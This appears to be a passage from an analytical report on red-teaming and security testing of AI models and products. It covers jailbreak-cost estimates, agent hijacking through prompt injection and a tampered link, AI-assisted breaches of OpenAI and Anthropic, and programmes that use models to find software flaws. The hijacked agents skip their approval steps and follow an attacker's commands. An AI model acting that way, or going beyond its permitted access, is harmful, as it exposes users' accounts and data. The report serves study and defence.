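| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

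Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, by choosing the building blocks that tend to work.

FAR.AI calculated these low average costs by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found, but an attacker needs only one. The report therefore also estimates what a careful attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. The estimates are $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology, where random search found none for either model. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*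 (2026), claims that $58 was enough to draw harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. This appears to conflict with the full report, in which neither method found a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

Google DeepMind replied that not all jailbreaks are equally severe. This is a fair point about the count of 249, since FAR.AI gave every universal jailbreak the same weight and did not check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. Its outside experts also disagreed about how harmful some of the chemistry and explosives requests were. But the reply is a limited defence. An attack counted only if it extracted specific, usable instructions for most of the requests in a domain, so these were not trivial lapses. Google also can't assume that jailbroken answers will be poor, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost little skill in OpenAI's experiment.

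FAR.AI combined the results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, such that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably extracts dangerous help. FAR.AI deliberately kept the bar low by including only attacks that other developers already defend against in their own products, for example with filters on requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and classifiers that read its activations. A developer whose model fails therefore can't claim that no better defense is known. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, and FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure.

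*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI's earlier work, including red-teaming of GPT-5, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. Developers who have seen a tester's methods may do better in that tester's next round, though Google's poor result suggests that any such advantage was not decisive.

### What 1,000 failed attacks can show

Suppose a share p of all possible attacks would work against a model. The chance that n attacks drawn at random all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that fits a clean result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

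(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 random attacks and no success, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That sounds reassuring, but FAR.AI's building blocks allow over 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. A clean result for Fable 5 is therefore compatible with a very large number of working attacks made from the same parts. (The calculation is approximate, because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over 23 basic strategies.)

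The figure of about $14,000 rests on the same rule. FAR.AI multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per attack and the number of attacks someone would have to try. For a model with no successful attacks, the team used the highest success rate that the rule of three allows. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many attacks on the same model and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled. The report gives the same minimum for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and even Grok 4.5 in biology, so readers cannot tell from it which of the two top models is harder to break.

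Scoring errors further weaken a clean result. Human reviewers checked 600 graded answers from an earlier round and found that the grader had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the hundreds of jailbreaks of Grok and Gemini. But the grader missed 23.6% of the answers that the reviewers considered real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If these misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fall short of the threshold. They were evidently not spread quite evenly, because ten biological jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold. Still, finding no jailbreaks in biology is less reliable evidence than finding none in cyber, where the grader missed 11%.

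The rule of three also applies only to attacks chosen at random. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a random attack had a 2% chance of being universal, while the expert's attacks had a 46% chance. The expert failed completely against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence in those models' favour. However, the expert didn't tailor the 500 attacks to any model, and FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much at this scale. An adaptive attacker could start from a near miss and keep refining it.

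### "No universal jailbreak found" after many hours

Developers often report hours of testing instead of numbers of attacks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming that model's safeguards before launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wrote this on the day the government restricted the model, when it had a strong reason to stress the strength of its safeguards, but it also said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

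A version of the rule of three applies to hours of testing. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, 3,000 hours without one would mean, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than 1,000 hours on average. But hours of testing differ from one another much more than random draws from a list do. An expert who can see the classifier's scores may learn more in an afternoon than a newcomer does in a month, and a thousand people who each spend an hour on obvious tricks are no substitute for one person who spends a thousand hours on a hard one.

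GPT-5.6 Sol is a good check on such claims because several teams attacked it with different methods within a few weeks. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best attack it found solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on, and none after further work on the safeguards. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its testing before launch, often within hours, and some worked for long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before it published the system card on 9 July, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

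FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the following week and found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI may have fixed the flaws that UK AISI reported, and UK AISI could see the safeguards' exact rules and the monitor's reasoning, while FAR.AI could not. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from FAR.AI's result that universal jailbreaks of this model were out of reach.

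UK AISI had also found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* adds that the jailbreak took six hours of expert work and that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying OpenAI's repair. FAR.AI later ran its 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. The repair may have worked, but fixed attacks cannot confirm that it did.

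A total number of hours also doesn't show what the testers were looking for. OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5, and at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day of release, according to SC Media. One of them obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. These were not universal jailbreaks, and a Molotov cocktail is far less dangerous than the biological weapons OpenAI was most worried about, so the claims don't show that the 5,000 hours were wasted. Safeguards can also be stronger in one domain than in another. The monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 95% of the high-risk biology material in OpenAI's own difficult test cases, but only 81% of the high-risk cyber material.

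Definitions of a universal attack also vary. Sharma and colleagues require an attack to work on a majority of the requests in a domain, so one that worked on 60% would be universal by their definition but not by FAR.AI's. Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 describes a method that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities, without giving a percentage. The Amazon technique was narrow, so it did not contradict the statement.

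Clean results also go out of date when the safeguards change. Anthropic has retrained Fable 5's cyber and biology classifiers since its pre-launch tests. FAR.AI's test also came before the biology classifier changed, and a model that refuses nearly everything in a field is hard to jailbreak there. Neither Anthropic's pre-launch tests nor FAR.AI's clean result shows how well the more permissive biology classifier resists attack.

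## Testing the developer's own products and systems

ChatGPT and Claude are web services as well as models. They have accounts, servers and connections to other companies' software, any of which can contain the same flaws as an online shop. For example, a badly built login page can leak users' data even if the chatbot refuses every dangerous request.

### Why agents make ordinary flaws worse

An agent that works for a user needs that user's permissions, for example to read email or open company files. Anyone who takes control of the agent gets the same permissions.

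The security firm Zenity found a flaw in OpenAI's Workspace Agents in 2026. It resembled cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a logged-in victim's browser send a request the victim never intended. One click on a tampered link created a new agent under the victim's account, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. The agent reused the victim's existing app permissions, skipped the approval steps for sensitive actions, and checked the attacker's inbox for new instructions every five minutes. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw within four days of being notified by removing a parameter from the web address, without having to retrain a model.

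Hijacking an agent with planted instructions is harder to prevent. CAISI, writing on NIST's website, calls it the latest form of an age-old computer security problem. Attackers could also trick older programs into treating data as commands, but programmers can usually keep the two apart. A language model, however, receives its user's instructions and a stranger's web page as the same kind of text. OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*. A developer therefore has to build the rest of the product to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, and ordinary software flaws can remove that protection.

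### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 is the clearest example. CAISI's team, which included cybersecurity and AI specialists, found two conventional flaws with help from ChatGPT Agent itself. OpenAI's security measures made the flaws look useless at first. (OpenAI says that CAISI thought so, while CyberScoop attributes the belief to OpenAI's engineers.) But when the team combined them with a hijacking of the agent, the attack got past several AI-based protections and would have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

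An attacker with a success rate of about 50% can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is about 87.5%. CAISI advises that repeated attempts may give more realistic results in hijacking tests.

According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse that does not count as a security vulnerability, and the program accepts a hijack only if it works at least half the time. The rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes some dangerous attacks. An attack that works only 10% of the time still has a 65% chance of succeeding against at least one of ten users.

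A chain of exploits fails if any part fails, so OpenAI could stop this attack within one business day without making the agent immune to hijacking. The same kind of hijack might still work if combined with a different flaw.

It is risky to dismiss a flaw because nobody can yet see how to exploit it. A bounty that pays by severity would probably have offered little for either of these flaws alone, so a bounty hunter might well have stopped working on them. CAISI's team kept going and had the mix of skills to combine them.

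### Hacktron's route into OpenAI

A year later, Hacktron got into OpenAI's private code under the company's bug bounty, without attacking a model. On 23 July 2026, its researchers found a flaw in how Discourse, the service that hosts OpenAI's community forum, processed certain image files. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write an exploit, but it failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day Claude had found a way to exploit the flaw, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report.

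The exploit gave the researchers access to the forum's server, where they found authentication tokens, strings that prove to a website that a user has logged in. To their surprise, ChatGPT also accepted these tokens, some of which belonged to OpenAI employees. The Journal describes access to one employee's account, while Hacktron's post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), claims access to "multiple". From there the researchers could reach OpenAI's repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting service. They used ChatGPT to read files in a private repository named Monorepo. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that Monorepo holds the company's algorithmic secrets, but that they did not think it held the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

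To prove their access, the researchers proposed adding their team's name to a documentation file, but OpenAI did not accept the change. The researchers say they stopped once they realised they could reach sensitive data, and Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* reports that they neither studied nor downloaded the source code. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of the repository's metadata and of code changes. This broadly supports their account, although it means they did see some private material.

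Discourse learned of its flaw on 25 July and fixed it the same day. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem on its side within 14 hours by restricting what the forum's tokens could do and cancelling the affected ones. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500.

Claude wrote the exploit for the forum software, and the researchers carried out the other steps by hand, though some headlines gave Claude most of the credit. The team could not exploit the flaw with Opus 4.8 one day but could the next, after a new model came out. A company that leaves a flaw unrepaired because it looks too hard to exploit may have to reconsider with every model release.

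It is less clear whether a criminal could have done the same. Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI and got paid* describes the tools as regular Claude and Codex subscriptions. The Journal and Tom's Hardware report that the researchers had a version of Claude with fewer cyber restrictions, which Anthropic offers to qualified security professionals. Their account is more detailed and probably right. But limiting that version to professionals may not keep many criminals out, since the security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that illicit access to such accounts sells for as little as $800.

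### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

Anthropic runs a bug bounty on HackerOne that pays for technical flaws in its systems and, by invitation only, for universal jailbreaks. In early October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, reported through the programme that it had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Its AI agents had found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, they reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages.

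The 12 hours don't include the several days that Cathedral's human researchers had already spent trying and failing to get in. Anthropic says the researchers first attacked its own software and only then turned to outside tools, according to Inc. Russia, which summarises a Washington Post report. TechRadar's account suggests that agents succeeded where people could not, but Cathedral changed its target as well as its method, so the agents may not deserve all the credit.

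Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It kept the affected services off until the suppliers confirmed their repairs. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and called them serious, and he thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

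Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without a record of what the agents did. The dispute also illustrates a difficulty with bounties. Companies want proof that a flaw matters, but finders get the most convincing proof by going further into the system, where they are more likely to see private data. Hacktron's harmless edit to a documentation file was a sensible compromise. Such restraint is harder with autonomous agents, because they may open many files before a person reviews what they have found.

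### What OpenAI changed

After the July incidents, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to defence. Greg Brockman, its president, said they found and fixed a number of serious issues. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*, the engineers used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to investigate findings, reproduce flaws in isolated environments and prepare patches for review. OpenAI is now building what it calls a Defense Factory, an automated operation that continuously finds, checks and repairs flaws. Google is exploring the same approach, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*.

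On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would join its next security sprint and use OpenAI's models alongside its own teams "to challenge our defenses". Cathedral had reported its findings to Anthropic about a month earlier.

Hacktron's researchers will also work with OpenAI's engineers and, according to Zhang, give priority to connections with third-party services. This is a good target, since Hacktron and Cathedral both got in through other companies' software. Hacktron, which in July had needed a model from one of OpenAI's rivals, has access to OpenAI's models through Daybreak Red, part of the company's programme for security professionals. CyberScoop reports that Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities and is less likely to refuse such work.

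OpenAI raised its bug bounties on the same day as the Cathedral announcement. It pays within a range for medium, high and critical findings, and the midpoints of those ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Press reports often describe this less exactly, as a fourfold increase for critical flaws. The maximum base payment for a critical flaw in a core product is now $30,000. For exceptional findings it is still $100,000, a limit OpenAI raised from $20,000 in 2025.

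Bonuses make up the rest of the headline figure. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives multipliers of 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, with a further bonus for loyal participants. OpenAI's example of an exceptional finding comes to $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

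The same multipliers explain OpenAI's other example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the payment would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 increased by all three bonuses. A newcomer who found the same flaw in an older feature would get about $34,500, assuming the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing.

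Punto Informatico considers OpenAI's old bounties low compared with those of its competitors, and notes that Parameter Labs got only $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats. OpenAI will apply the new ranges to reports it has not yet paid for, and will top up bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. Hacktron had received its $6,500 by September, too early for a top-up.

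### Partnership or open bounty

An open bounty attracts far more people than a company could hire. OpenAI's programme, which runs on the Bugcrowd platform, drew over 4,500 hackers in its early days. Many were beginners, and a Bugcrowd executive called the initial response "noisy" in The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. OpenAI paid for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. AI tools can now produce large numbers of plausible but false reports, and the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 partly for this reason. OpenAI's bonus for reproducible proof should help, though the company does not present it as a response to this problem.

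Bounty hunters choose their own targets. OpenAI can offer them extra money to test new features, but it can't make them examine a dull part of the system. It can ask a partner to do that. A partner can also work with the engineers who built the system, which reduces the time spent guessing how it works.

Hacktron reached private code and Cathedral reached internal messages as ordinary participants in a bug bounty. They started with roughly the same knowledge as a criminal, so their success is good evidence of the danger from outside attackers. A partner with inside help will probably find more flaws, but some of them may be ones that no outsider could have found.

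The choice between a partnership and a bounty seems to matter less for the speed of repairs. OpenAI made repairs within one business day of CAISI's report, reportedly within 14 hours of Hacktron's and within four days of Zenity's. Somebody chose to publicise these cases, so the repairs may have been faster than average. A partner's main advantage is that it can help test the repair afterwards, as Cathedral's chief executive says his firm will do at OpenAI.

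For secrecy, a developer has reason to prefer partnerships to open bounties. OpenAI knows who its partners are and can agree with them in advance on what they may access. In an open bounty, the company may first see an intruder in its systems and learn only later that the intruder meant to report the flaw. Anthropic was in this position when its monitoring detected Cathedral.

The public probably learns more from bounties. OpenAI's policy is to list confirmed flaws on a disclosure page and credit finders who want it. Zenity and Hacktron also published their own accounts, Hacktron's on 18 September, almost eight weeks after the breach. Hacktron's partnership announcement does not mention a right to publish. If the agreement resembles OpenAI's contracts with outside model testers, Hacktron will need written approval before it describes what it finds. That would make it harder for the public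 to learn of another breach like July's.

For this reason, a partnership is a useful addition to a bounty but a poor replacement for one. Security firms may also care less about the size of the bounty than about the freedom to publish. Cathedral, which investors value at $1.4 billion, did not need the prize money, and a well-publicised breach can lead to paid work or better access. Hacktron earned $6,500 from its break-in and then became OpenAI's partner.

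## Giving security firms a model to find flaws in other software

Developers also give selected organisations powerful models to find flaws in other companies' software, like those that Hacktron and Cathedral used, before criminals do. In these programmes the model is the testing tool, and the target may be a web browser, a bank's payment system or a code library that a few volunteers maintain.

### Project Glasswing

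Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model it had decided not to release. It judged Mythos better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it expected other developers to have similar models soon. It therefore offered Mythos first to organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all with headquarters in the US: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

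Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to examine source code, test finished programs without seeing the source, and stage simulated break-ins. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

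At first, members had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic began letting them share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual disclosure standards, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). An Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had initially asked for confidentiality (The Wall Street Journal, cited by Tech Brew). The old rule was hard to defend for shared code, because a flaw that a bank finds in an open-source library also affects every other company that uses the library.

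In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these organisations could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had also joined.

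That month, Claude Fable 5 gave the public access to a version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with cyber classifiers. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes those classifiers for approved users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divides access into three tiers.

| Tier | What it permits | Who can get it |
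|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws | Security teams, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team Access | Also simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test | Companies' and governments' own red teams, and testing firms, but no individuals |
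| Specialized Access | Also tests of high-risk systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | A limited group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government; existing Glasswing members move here |

The tiers make a large difference. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten exercises that each require a multi-stage cyberattack, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access the model completed 4, and with Red Team Access it was never blocked and completed 34. The low score for Defense Access is intentional, because that tier is not meant for staging attacks.

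### OpenAI's Daybreak partners

OpenAI reaches most defenders through security companies they already pay. It started the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program in June 2026 and expanded it on 10 August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names sixteen firms. Nine sell advice and testing: Accenture, IBM, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, KPMG, PwC, NCC Group and SpecterOps. The other seven are technology companies: Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos, Akamai, Fortinet and Cloudflare.

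Daybreak partners use one of two tiers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for defensive tasks such as finding flaws and checking patches. Hacktron gets specially trained models through Daybreak Red, which OpenAI intends for closely supervised work such as red-teaming.

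A partner's clients receive results but do not get access to the model itself. If a hospital hires one of the sixteen firms, for example, the two agree on which systems the firm may test, and the firm runs the model, reviews what it finds and sends the hospital the results. A partner can also build the model into a security product that gives customers only "curated outputs". Anthropic does much the same with Mythos 5. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the example of a tool that suggests patches but offers users no way to request an exploit.

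This restriction is sensible because clients who cannot write prompts are unable to direct the model at somebody else's network. The risk then lies with the partners, whose own staff have direct access. OpenAI may require identity checks, logging and human oversight, but large consultancies have many employees and accounts to monitor. The findings are also dangerous, because a report on an unpatched flaw could help an attacker, even one without access to the model.

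Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both Glasswing and Daybreak, and Accenture also red-teams Anthropic's models. A small group of large firms therefore has early access to the best tools from both developers and can charge for work that uses them.

### How a finding becomes a patch

Anthropic publishes detailed figures for its own search of open-source software. The flaws it found include one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Programs rely on such libraries to check certificates, the files that prove a website is genuine. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake bank website look legitimate to visitors.

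When Claude finds a distinct crash or suspected flaw, Anthropic counts it as a candidate before anyone has checked it, and Claude gives it a first severity rating. Anthropic then passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, discards false alarms and rates the severity again. If the flaw is real and nobody has already fixed it, the maintainers privately receive a detailed report.

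Other candidates skip this review and go straight to the maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to labeling reports that came from AI and including a possible patch where its tools have produced one. The maintainers decide whether they agree with the report, write or adapt a fix, and release it. They may also publish an advisory or get a CVE number, a public identifier for a known flaw. The wolfSSL flaw was given the number CVE-2026-5194, and the maintainers had patched it by late May. Anthropic's list contains more than a dozen CVE numbers for wolfSSL.

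Under the policy in force until the end of 2026, Anthropic publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. In the meantime, it puts a hash of the finding in a public ledger. A hash is a string of characters computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. A match doesn't prove that the finding was correct, because the details of a false alarm would match their hash too.

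### Where findings get stuck

The figures below, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November, cover findings of every severity in open-source software. They exclude what Glasswing members found in their own systems.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
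| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports, 1.7% of candidates |

The backlog is largest at the first stage, where roughly 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, have neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. Another 4,100 or so have passed review but have not been reported. Some of these are duplicates or flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Almost 4,500 more flaws have been reported but have no known patch.

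Delay causes problems even if no attacker finds the flaw. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so the reviewers' work on those was largely wasted. The list of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for criminals, though there is no sign that Cathedral's agents came near it.

Patching has improved since the spring. In May maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6.1%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November the share had doubled to 12.4%, while the number of reports had more than tripled. Many of the November reports were probably still within their 90 days, since Garrity had counted only about 2,300 reported findings in the ledger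 about two months earlier, so the 12.4% figure makes maintainers look slower than they are.

### Figures that are easy to misread

Press accounts often pair two numbers from different searches in the project's early weeks, more than 10,000 serious flaws and 1,094 confirmed ones. The ratio between them, about a tenth, is therefore not a success rate. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, attributes the 10,000 to about 50 partners looking through their own software. The 1,094 came from Anthropic's search of open-source software, in which Mythos had rated 6,202 candidates as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real (90.6%) and 1,094 as both real and serious (62.4%).

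The partners' total has since grown to at least 129,000 verified flaws, which Glasswing members found in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic's own search of open-source software had found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total are of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that only 33 organisations supplied the partners' data, an average of about 3,900 flaws each, and that over 9,300 patches had come out. If each patch fixed one flaw, that would be about 7% of the total. One patch can fix several flaws, and a company may reasonably leave minor flaws for later, but even large companies with paid engineers seem to be far behind on fixes.

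A third figure comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the number in the trade press. Anthropic's dashboard, on the same site as the ledger, gives 629. Between Garrity's count and VulnCheck's, the ledger gained 15 fixes while the dashboard gained 208. The ledger may lag behind because Anthropic updates it in batches and holds back most details until the disclosure period ends. But Anthropic's glossary does not explain the gap, and it should, because Anthropic asks outsiders to rely on its figures.

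Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Withholding them is normal during an embargo. The ledger addresses part of his complaint because it will let outsiders check old claims as the details come out, but they cannot yet check most of the 37,966 candidates.

### What maintainers think of the reports

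The 94.2% confirmation rate may overstate the share of reports worth reading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will not fix, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the code. The rate also covers only findings that a firm reviewed, and almost two thirds of the reports went out without that review.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have been less impressed. According to Garrity, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that of five findings from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a real vulnerability. VulnCheck reports that curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a newer tool that VulnCheck says leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Curl is only one project,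 and experts have searched it for years, so other maintainers may get better results. A reviewing firm and a maintainer can also judge the same finding differently and both be right, because the firm mainly checks whether the problem is real, while the maintainer also has to decide whether it matters in a program they know well.

Claude and the maintainers also disagree about severity. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Some drop is to be expected, because Anthropic deliberately sends out the findings that look most serious. Still, a maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have treated almost every finding as urgent. Anthropic says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating if the two differ.

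Many maintainers were overloaded before Glasswing began. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported in March 2026 that maintainers' inboxes were being flooded with AI-written reports that lacked specific details, according to the maintainers themselves. Security reports to the curl project had doubled within a year, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank. Good reports also take time to handle, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down so they could design patches. Anthropic was not always careful about what it sent. Its November report totals fell because it discovered that many of the findings it had sent were duplicates of one another.

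Anthropic now promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. But it is also shortening its publication deadline, which is currently 90 days. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and after 45 days otherwise. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If a maintainer does not respond within 15 days, Anthropic will take the flaw to an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes.

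There is a case for a thirty-day deadline, since other people have similar models and a criminal may find in April a flaw that Claude found in March. Anthropic also reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the average leaves out the slow cases, which were still open. Thirty days may be plenty for a company with a security team, but attackers will probably learn of a flaw in a neglected library with one volunteer before there is a patch, unless Anthropic sends such projects very few reports at a time.

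### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Mythos reportedly also found flaws in classified US government systems within hours during a test. An official cautioned that finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, and the number of flaws found does not show how many an enemy could use. Classified networks normally have no connection to the internet, so an outsider who knew of a flaw would still need a way in, and other defences might then stop the attack.

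The caveat is less reassuring for ordinary software. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, at an estimated cost of about $2,000 each. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

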